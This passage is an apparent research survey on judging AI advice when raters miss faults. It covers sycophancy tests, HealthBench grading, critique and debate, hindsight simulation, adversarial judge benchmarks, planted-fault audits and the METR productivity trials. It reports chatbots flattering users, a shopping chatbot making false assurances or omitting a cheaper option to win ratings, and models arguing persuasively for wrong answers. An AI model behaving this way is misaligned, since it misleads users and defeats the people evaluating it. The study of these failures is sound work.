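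Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models on 500 scenarios, in which another language model plays a user who adapts to the replies over five messages. Some models yielded under sustained pressure. Telling models to put accuracy first could make them cold and dismissive, which a developer who tracked only a sycophancy score could mistake for progress. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they told models to be less validating "when it is appropriate to do so". The models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every prompt or to almost none.

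### How people checked the graders

All of these tests use language models as graders, and people have checked some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Test | Human check of the grader |
|---|---|
| SycEval | 20 mathematical and 20 medical items |
| Gupta and colleagues' audit of SycEval | Four people labelled 48 answers. Agreement beyond chance was 0.70 between the grader and their majority, and 0.63 between pairs of people |
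| CAP | The description of the method mentions none, although each answer had to begin with an explicit verdict |
| ELEPHANT | Three people labelled 450 answers, and the grader matched their majority at least 83% of the time on each behaviour |
| SycoDrift | As described earlier, the grader matched people's labels on about 92% of 398 answers |

The people who supplied the labels for ELEPHANT and SycoDrift discussed their disagreements, in ELEPHANT's case after a trial round. High agreement therefore shows that the grader can apply the researchers' definition of sycophancy, but not that other people would consider the same answers sycophantic or that the answers did any harm.

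### Faults that nobody has named

Each test measures a behaviour that its designers had already described, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. Cheng and colleagues found GPT-4o highly sycophantic and Gemini the least so, the reverse of what SycEval had found. Yang and colleagues used SycEval to test models' responses to pushback and ELEPHANT to test social sycophancy. They found that instruction tuning lowered all three models' sycophancy scores on SycEval but raised them on ELEPHANT. A developer who had used only SycEval would have concluded that this training made the models less sycophantic.

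How testers access a model also matters. Most testers send prompts through a programming interface, while most users type into a website or app, where the developer may have added instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two access modes using 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs of stories from ELEPHANT and, as its title indicates, finds a difference.

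The failure rates are also poor estimates of how often users encounter sycophancy, because designers tend to keep the prompts that cause it. *PersistBench* by Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tests whether stored memories of a user's beliefs distort later answers. The median failure rate for 18 models was 97 per cent on the sycophancy prompts, which the researchers had found with a search that favoured prompts other models had failed. The benchmark also includes 100 prompts where the model needs the memories to answer well, so a model cannot do well overall by ignoring its memories.

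None of the four main tests would detect the mistake in the reply about the medical test, because the reply was not sycophantic. A sycophancy score of zero would therefore not be evidence that the model's pleasing answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy test could catch the mistake if it included her question.

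## Better-informed judges: experts, assistance and hindsight

When there is no answer key, researchers can get better-informed human judgements by choosing judges with relevant training, having another model point out faults, or showing judges what the advice led to.

### Physicians' criteria as a scoring guide

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, uses physicians' knowledge without requiring them to rate every new model. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for what an answer should or should not contain. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader records only whether the answer met it. The points range from −10 to +10, and an answer's score is its total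 divided by the positive points available.

An invented rubric for the woman with the positive test might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | "99 per cent" reply | Corrected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the disease's rarity lowers her chance of having it | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a second test | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Met | Met |
| Treats the test's accuracy as her chance of having the disease | −10 | Met | Not met |
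| Total | | −6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A lay rater might well prefer the first reply because it is short and confident. The rubric gives it four points for clarity but deducts ten for the error, because a physician decided in advance what an answer had to get right.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that good features can make up for bad ones. Suppose the invented rubric also took off 10 points for telling the woman to start treatment at once. A reply that met every positive criterion but added this instruction would score 50 per cent, the same as a two-line reply that told her plainly to have a second test. A developer looking for dangerous answers should therefore examine the negative criteria separately.

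Long answers have more chances to earn positive points. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, adjusts its scores for length.

### How far the grader and the physicians agree

GPT-4.1 grades the responses in HealthBench, so OpenAI had to check that it applies the criteria as physicians would. The check used 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the data, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

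GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 when its grades were compared with the physicians' grades. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer met and criteria that it failed. Plain agreement would be misleading, because the physicians marked 77 per cent of the criteria as met. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

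The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. In their review of automatic judges in healthcare, Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.57 to 0.71 between the grader and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. If each had marked a random 77 per cent of criteria as met, two physicians would have disagreed on about 35 per cent of cases. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore only about 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

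Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagreed. Differences in physicians' leniency explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4 per cent when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2 per cent when nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty therefore did not seem to be the main cause of disagreement.

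Fuller prompts could reduce some of this disagreement, although the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. A majority vote could not settle most of it, because 94 per cent of the cases had exactly two physicians.

A grader matched to experts also reproduces their errors. If physicians based a criterion on advice that later evidence overturned, a grader that applied the criterion perfectly would take points off every model that gave the newer advice.

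*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence, and generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that guidelines have limits too because they are human summaries of the evidence. They add that when a benchmark treats human opinion as the truth, it is hard to identify a model that is better than any expert.

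### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

In the MultiPref preference dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) focuses on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. On 9.2 per cent of these, or about 265 pairs, the two groups chose opposite winners. On another 14.4 per cent, one group chose a winner and the other declared a tie.

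Despite these differences, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying on this. He estimates that, with the same amount of disagreement and evenly spaced models, changing the group of raters would change at least one model's position on 86 per cent of leaderboards with ten models, and on almost all of those with twenty.

Three automatic judges, two Qwen models and one from Google's Gemma family, agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer would therefore get a better validation result for any of these judges by hiring crowdworkers rather than experts. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences during training, but he could not test this.

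Jha's comparison does not show that the experts were right. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs in the whole collection, so one expert's choice is a weak standard for judging an individual answer.

In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, lay raters missed many endorsements. The study gives firmer evidence about a particular fault because those raters had a simplified version of the trained raters' scoring guide. They did notice something about the answers, since they identified the role the model was playing 48 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

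However, the trained raters also had difficulty rating endorsement. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on soothing. Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another on endorsement (0.08), yet their average rating agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.41. Averaging removes some noise, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the lay raters' weakness was partly inconsistency, which a larger panel would reduce.

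Lay raters can also be too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers rated the same examples of supportive communication on 21 aspects of empathy, and the crowdworkers gave higher average marks on 18. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, so a designer could not remove the difference by subtracting a constant from the crowdworkers' marks.

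### Critique and debate

A rater may not need expertise if someone else points out the fault. In a method called critique, a second model lists the answer's problems before the rater decides. For the reply about the medical test, it might explain that there are about ten false positives for every true positive. The woman would probably not have found this error herself, but she could check the arithmetic once she saw it.

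Critics also report faults that do not exist, and these false reports can outweigh the benefit of using a critic when most answers are sound. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and that a rater working alone notices 30 of the faults and never rejects a sound answer. A critic then correctly identifies 80 of the faults, and the rater accepts 72 of those criticisms. But the critic also reports faults in 180 of the 900 sound answers, and the rater believes 90 of those reports.

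| | Faulty answers found | Sound answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 30 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 70 |
| Rater with critic | 78 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 112 |

The critic more than doubles the rater's sensitivity, but the rater makes more mistakes overall. Whether the critic is worth using depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful answer than to reject a sound one.

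In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models they had trained to criticise computer code found more bugs than people paid to review code, but also described bugs that weren't there. People working with one of these models found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though they could quote passages to the judges. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after a debate. Language-model judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

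Having an opponent matters because the other side can point out that a quotation is invented or incomplete. The models that Wen and colleagues trained also argued for their answers, but nobody argued against them, and evaluators approved more of the wrong ones. Debate works best when both sides can appeal to evidence that the judge accepts, such as the text of a story, but a quarrel between friends often has no such text.

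Judges may also begin with a strong opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. Compared with a single AI adviser, debate improved accuracy by up to about 15 per cent among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only about 5 per cent among sceptics. Debate can therefore help people inclined towards the wrong answer, but perhaps much less than it helps people who only lack information.

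*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that expert-written criteria also help automatic judges, raising their accuracy on RubricBench, a test of scoring guides, by about 27 per cent compared with criteria written by a language model. The paper warns against having the same model write and apply the criteria, because this inflates the scores.

### Ratings after the consequences

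People who rate a conversation when it ends are partly predicting how things will turn out. For example, a customer who has just chosen a television with a chatbot's help has to guess whether it will be satisfactory, and the chatbot has influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tried to remove this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before they gave their rating.

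In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate different sums:

immediate value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s).

Here s is a possible outcome, U(s) is its value to the customer, b(s) is the customer's belief in that outcome after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability the simulator assigns to it. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot's false assurances leave the customer 95 per cent sure that the television is suitable, the immediate value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the simulator assigns a 30 per cent chance that it is suitable, the simulated value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The simulator may also be wrong, since the true chance could be zero, but the chatbot cannot improve its score by making the customer more optimistic.

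Liang and colleagues built an artificial shop with three versions of each product. The customer needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about it only from the chatbot. They gave each result a utility score of 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

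The experiments used small Llama models, now several generations old, and a larger Llama model that played the customer and simulated the outcomes. Llama 2 7B trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. The version trained on hindsight ratings had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, and everyone gave a second rating from 1 to 5.

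| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A benchmark matched to the first ratings would score the two models equally, while one matched to the second would score them more than a point apart on a five-point scale. The same people rated the same conversations both times, so the difference came from what they knew.

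Two parts of this result depend less on the simulation than one might expect. In the study with people, the outcome was a fact about the artificial shop, so no model had to predict it. In training, Liang and colleagues also tried a much weaker simulator, the same small model they were training, and utility was 0.12, only a little lower than with the large simulator. A simulator can evidently make mistakes and still be useful, as long as it does not base its predictions on the chatbot's claims.

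The choice of consequences to show matters more. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement. The simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper model, so the customer had no reason to lower the rating. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method when hindsight is partial.

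The shop is also an unusually easy case, because the advice can be checked against a table of product features. For the man with the guest list, a simulator would have to predict how his friend will react and whether their mutual friends will take sides. A language model that tends to take the user's side might predict that everything will turn out well for him. Observing the real consequences would avoid this problem, but would mean waiting for them.

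### Choosing help to suit the fault

The designs require very different amounts of time and money. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that the 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months. However, developers can now apply their criteria to a new model automatically. The shopping study's 200 participants took a median of just under five minutes and earned $1.10 each, or $220 in total. That excludes the cost of building the simulation, and a realistic simulation of medical or personal advice would cost more.

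| Design | Cost and speed | Faults it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written rubric | Slow and expensive to write, quick to reuse | Errors and omissions that specialists anticipate | Repeats mistakes in the criteria |
| Expert ratings | Expensive for every new answer | Subtle faults that need training to recognise | Experts often disagree |
| Critique | One extra model answer, plus reading time | Errors that a rater can check once shown | Invented faults |
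| Debate | Several model answers and more reading | False claims that an opponent can disprove | Depends on evidence the judge accepts |
| Simulated hindsight | Quick once the simulation exists | Bad outcomes that appear after the conversation | Misses consequences that the simulation leaves out |

Any of these designs could help when raters miss a fault. For the question about the medical test, critique would probably require the fewest resources. A rubric is more practical for a developer who wants to test many models on the same question. Hindsight would add little unless the simulation included the result of a second test.

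Giving raters more information helps less when they like the fault. The man already knows that his friend's son was ill, so a critic who mentions the fever tells him nothing new. A debater could put his friend's side more forcefully, but the man would still be judging his own case. An expert has the advantage of judging someone else's case, as the forum readers in the sycophancy tests did, and may also recognise an endorsement that other outsiders miss.

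Hindsight could change the man's own rating if it showed him losing friends he wanted to keep, but he might stay satisfied. To count the harm to his friend, the simulation would have to include her view of the outcome, and its designers would have to decide how much weight to give that view.

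## Known faults and measured outcomes

Experts, critics and simulated consequences can all improve a judgement, but the standard is still somebody's opinion of the answer. Testers don't have to rely on opinion when they have planted a fault in an answer, because they already know it is there. They can also run the program a model wrote, or measure what happened to people who took its advice.

### Pairs in which the worse answer looks better

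*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers for testing automatic judges. In every pair, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not. For 100 of the pairs, the researchers drew on existing preference data and corrected or discarded any pair without a clear winner. In the other 319, called adversarial, they tried to make the wrong answer more appealing than the right one.

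For the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers took an instruction and looked for a similar one that asked for something different. A weak model answered the first instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the second. If a user asked for a one-sentence summary of a recipe, the judge might see a clumsy but adequate summary and a polished, complete recipe that didn't follow the instruction. For other pairs, GPT-4 wrote the second instruction or an attractive but unhelpful answer, or the researchers wrote the pair by hand. They dropped most candidate pairs that judges using ChatGPT got right, then checked the rest themselves.

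| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain instructions | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best instructions | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Agreement between two experts | 90% | 95% |

The reward model was right 38 per cent of the time, less often than if it had guessed, so it usually preferred the wrong answer. A developer who trained a language model with it would have rewarded polish over doing what the user asked. The figure does not show how often the reward model makes this mistake in ordinary use, because the researchers selected pairs that fool judges.

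The judges in the study performed similarly on three earlier collections of human preferences, including MT-Bench, but differed widely on LLMBar. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with the earlier collections would have had little reason to pay for the one that did better on LLMBar.

### Current tests and scores

Researchers still use LLMBar. *VERA* (October 2026), a paper on training small judges, reports that its method raised accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 59.6 to 65.0 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 57.1 to 70.2 per cent for one with 14 billion.

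A polished wrong answer can also widen the gap between a cheap judge and a stronger one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that gives verdicts without reasons, with 16 others, including GPT-6 Astra. JEV was within three percentage points of Astra on ordinary preference pairs. It was 13.5 points behind on pairs from another test, RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately. JEV's stated confidence was also less useful for predicting its mistakes on such pairs.

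*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tests judges on whole conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, with one flaw planted in one of the assistant's replies. The flaw might be an invented answer to a question the document does not cover, or a later reply that contradicts an earlier one. The judge must say which conversation is better, which reply contains the flaw and what type of flaw it is. It gets credit only if all three are right.

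The 21 judges' scores are strength ratings on the same kind of scale as Chatbot Arena's, with each conversation pair treated as an opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, GPT-5.5 second with 1,867, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b last with 762. The 1,197-point gap between first and last multiplies the odds of getting a pair right by about 980. If the weakest judge had a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular pair right, the strongest would have a chance of about 91 per cent. The scores rank the judges but do not measure the share of flaws each one caught.

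The judges' ranking also depends on which model wrote the flaws. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations, it rose from eleventh place to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, but the order of the other judges hardly changed.

### Estimating a judge's sensitivity

A tester can directly calculate the share of faults that a judge catches. Suppose she takes 100 sound answers and makes a copy of each with one known fault. Fifty copies contain a statistical error like the one in the reply about the medical test, and the other fifty endorse conduct that the original corrected. She gives the judge every answer separately, in random order. If the judge flags 84 of the faulty copies, its estimated sensitivity is 84 per cent.

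A different 100 faults would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for a share p of n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With 84 of 100 faults caught, the interval runs from 76 to 90 per cent. With the same share of 400 faults caught, it would run from 80 to 87 per cent.

Running the judge again on the same faults adds much less information than planting new ones. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model audited 24 flawed statistical models three times each and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the study counted only 24 independent results and gave an interval of 80 to 99 per cent for the detection rate. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have produced a misleadingly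 narrow interval of 88 to 99 per cent.

Sensitivity also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a judge that flagged everything would catch every fault. Suppose the judge in the example flags 12 of the 100 sound originals. The difference between its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, 72 percentage points, is the increase in flagging caused by the faults.

In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 detected every flaw that the researchers had introduced by rewriting part of a study's reasoning. But it also rated the clean version as a medium or high risk in 18 of 22 comparisons.

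When faults are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's warnings. If 20 of 1,000 natural answers are faulty, only about one in eight of this judge's warnings will be correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Neda Ghafouri, 2026) makes a similar calculation for judges of AI systems that work with medical records. If 1 per cent of the records of the systems' work contained a fault, 25 per cent of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5 per cent did, 63 per cent would be correct.

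A tester who knows both rates can correct the judge's total with the same formula Sherwin gives for errors in a reference. If the judge flags 200 of 1,000 new answers, the estimated number of faulty answers is 111.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimate of a model's quality and lets them vary between kinds of answer.

That variation can change the result considerably. Suppose the judge caught 48 of the 50 statistical errors but only 36 of the 50 undeserved endorsements. If endorsements make up 80 per cent of the faults in real conversations, its sensitivity there will be

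0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 72% = 77%.

The confidence interval does not account for this, because it covers only chance variation among faults like those the tester planted.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find

A tester can plant only the faults she has thought of, and rough editing may make them easy to spot. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which a language model was asked to find errors planted in documents. The model found 75 per cent of the absurd insertions but only 50 per cent of the changes that reversed a statement's meaning. In the audit of statistical models, the one flaw the auditor missed was the smallest of its type.

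Comparing two answers can also make a planted fault easy to spot. If the answers are identical except for one sentence, the judge only has to examine that sentence. Tang and colleagues avoided this by generating the two conversations separately, and gave both assistants a chance to make the same mistake.

The judge can more often recognise an error that a tester adds to a sound answer than a natural fault, which may also come from a gap in knowledge that the judge shares.

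Quality control can remove the faults that all judges miss. *RankJudge* drops any pair on which every judge gets the same result, because such a pair cannot help to rank the judges, and then drops the hardest 5 per cent of the rest. The researchers checked 120 pairs and found that mistaken labels were concentrated among the hardest, which supports the second step. But the first step would also remove a genuine flaw that all 21 judges missed, and a developer would need to know about that flaw.

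Planted faults can be hard to detect. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes about 100,000 plausible but false code completions written by language models, which fooled three small OpenAI judges 78 per cent of the time on average. LLMBar's selection process also favoured difficult pairs. A judge's score on planted faults is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on what it would catch in practice. To measure that, a tester would need a sample of natural faults identified without the judge's help.

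Judges may also notice a fault and pass the answer anyway. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 often stated what was missing from a false definition and still accepted it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had called a faulty record safe. In nine of them, the judge had written in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. Tests that count only the final verdict cannot distinguish these judges from ones that missed the fault. A clearer instruction might be enough to correct judges that notice a fault but still pass the answer.

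### Results that a program can check

Code completions that imported nonexistent software packages fooled the most judges, 93 per cent on average. A judge that only reads the code cannot check whether a package exists, but a program can look up its name.

Code can be checked in a similar way, by running it. Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, and a model writes one that sorts the list and returns the item just past the halfway point. The program gives the right answer for any list of odd length, such as 3, 1, 2, but for 1, 2, 3, 10 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The code is short and tidy, so someone who tried only one or two odd-length lists would approve of it. A single test with an even-length list like the one above would expose the mistake.

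Testers hide some test cases so that a model cannot write a program that handles only those cases. The number of tests also matters, because a program that fails on a share q of all inputs will pass k randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − q)^k. A program that fails on 2 per cent of inputs will pass two random tests 96 per cent of the time and 34 tests 50 per cent of the time. Random tests therefore find rare failures slowly, so good testers deliberately include awkward inputs such as an empty list. In Wen and colleagues' study, a model that only had to pass the two simplest tests wrote faulty programs.

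Execution helps most on tasks where judges that only read the answers do worst. *JuICE* (2026) notes that GPT-4o, now an old model, was only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench's pairs. In the comparison by Li, Miao and colleagues, JEV scored 7 to 28 points below GPT-6 Astra on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer itself.

However, a check on the final result may miss a dangerous way of reaching it. Ghafouri tested this with AI systems that look up results and place orders in a simulated medical records system. She made 416 copies of 193 correct records of their work, adding one error to each copy, such as the wrong patient or a tenfold dose. In 38 copies, the system ordered treatment without first looking up the laboratory result it needed. The benchmark's own grader detected 91 per cent of the errors but passed all 38 of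 those copies because the order itself was correct.

Six automatic judges assessed the same records. Given only the task and the final answer, they could not distinguish faulty records from correct ones, and they flagged 56 per cent of the correct ones. Given every step, their detection rate was 75 percentage points higher than their false-alarm rate. The judges' majority verdict detected 87 per cent of the errors, and combining it with a program that checked each step against fixed rules raised this to 97 per cent.

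The errors in that experiment were artificial, and no clinician reviewed how serious they were. Ghafouri also ran the step checker on 587 unaltered records that the benchmark's grader had passed. It flagged nine. In all nine, the system had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified its decision, so a user who saw only the final answer would have had no reason to object.

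Hidden tests also miss anything their author did not write a test for. The median program could pass them all and still be hard for another person to maintain, or the user might have needed the average instead. For the woman with the positive test result, a program could check the arithmetic but not whether the explanation frightened her, and no comparable program exists for the man with the guest list.

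### Research ideas before and after the work

When no immediate check exists, researchers can wait for the outcome. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. The new study randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about their results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

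| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference was not statistically significant. The early ratings therefore overestimated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but the study does not establish which group was better in the end.

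The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would succeed and asked how exciting success would be. Afterwards, they saw that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives, and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

The scores could also have been lower because the researchers who carried out six of the AI ideas replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which reviewers could count as a weakness. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result.

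The final scores were still expert opinions, so this is only partly a test against an outcome. However, because the experts were judging experimental results, a persuasive proposal could no longer hide a method that did not work.

### Believed and measured speed

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared programmers' beliefs about how AI affects their speed with a more direct measurement. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools.

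The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

The programmers reported their own times, but they logged them task by task and usually recorded their screens. The random assignment matters more, because nobody can observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. A programmer who says AI saved him time has to imagine that comparison, and so does a user who says a chatbot's advice helped.

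The slowdown no longer describes AI tools well. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original programmers, second study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, second study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

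Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but neither interval rules out zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new estimates are more likely too low than too high.

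People's own estimates have risen too. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the gains are this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. The first trial is still good evidence that such a gap can occur, but the second trial cannot show whether it has closed.

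### A trial of pleasing advice

A similar trial could test whether advice that people like leaves them worse off. The Stanford experiments measured people's intentions immediately after they read a reply, and simulated hindsight only predicts the consequences. The trial would have to follow real disputes long enough to see what people did.

Suppose researchers recruit adults who are in a dispute with a friend or relative. Before anyone receives advice, independent assessors read each participant's account of the dispute and record whether the participant seems to be at fault. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to one of two chatbots. Both are warm and equally detailed, but one usually endorses the user's conduct, while the other corrects it when the assessors thought the user was at fault. Participants rate the advice immediately after the conversation. Three months later,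 interviewers who do not know which chatbot each participant used ask what happened.

The trial should assign each person, rather than each question, to a chatbot. METR could allow AI for one task and not the next, but a man who has been told he was right about his friend will still remember that when he asks about his brother.

The comparison between the endorsing chatbot and the correcting one could come out in several ways:

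| Immediate rating of endorsement | Later outcome of endorsement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Worse | The advice was approved but harmful |
| Higher | The same | It was pleasing, with no measured harm |
| Higher | Better | The assessors' idea of good advice was probably wrong |
| The same | Worse | Ratings missed the harm without favouring it |

**Size and cost.** Suppose 50 per cent of people who receive correction are on good terms with the other person after three months, compared with 40 per cent of those who receive endorsement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers need about

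(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² = 384

people in each group at the end. If 30 per cent drop out, they must recruit about 550 per group. A difference of five points instead of ten would require about four times as many. At $40 each, 1,100 participants would cost $44,000 before staff, interviews and computing. By comparison, pay for the 43 research projects and their reviews came to about $123,000, but each of those required weeks of skilled work.

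A three-month trial would take most of a year to plan, run and analyse, and developers might have replaced the model by then, so such trials are a poor way to approve individual releases. They are better suited to testing a kind of behaviour that later models may share, such as agreeing with users when they should be corrected. Researchers could also use the results as an independent check on faster tests, by seeing whether an automatic judge's scores predict the outcomes measured in the trial.

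**Dropout.** Of the 66 people who agreed to carry out a research idea, 23 dropped out, almost all for personal reasons. In a trial of advice, people might drop out because the advice went badly. Suppose 100 people start in each group and 70 answer the final questions. Of those 70, 35 have reconciled in the correction group and 28 in the endorsement group. If all 30 missing people in the endorsement group had also reconciled, and none of those missing from the correction group had, the true totals would be 58 for endorsement and 35 for correction, which would reverse the conclusion. This case is extreme, but it shows why researchers should pay people to stay, try to find out why others left, and report how much the result depends on the missing answers.

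Participants may also ignore their assignment. Someone who dislikes being corrected can put the same question to another chatbot. The researchers should ask participants whether they did this, but keep those who did in their original group for the main analysis. Removing them would leave the correction group with only the people who were willing to be corrected.

Researchers should not give participants advice that they are confident will cause harm. They could more easily defend comparing a chatbot that people already use with a version modified to correct its users, if the long-term effects of both are uncertain. They should exclude disputes that involve violence or a risk of self-harm, and set rules in advance for stopping the study early. Participants can agree to receive one of several styles of advice without knowing which one, and should learn the details afterwards.

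The friend on the other side of the dispute has not agreed to take part in the research. Asking for her account would give a much better picture of the harm, but it would also reveal that the man had discussed her with a chatbot. The researchers could contact her only if he agreed, and then ask for her consent, but the people who refused might be those whose disputes had gone worst.

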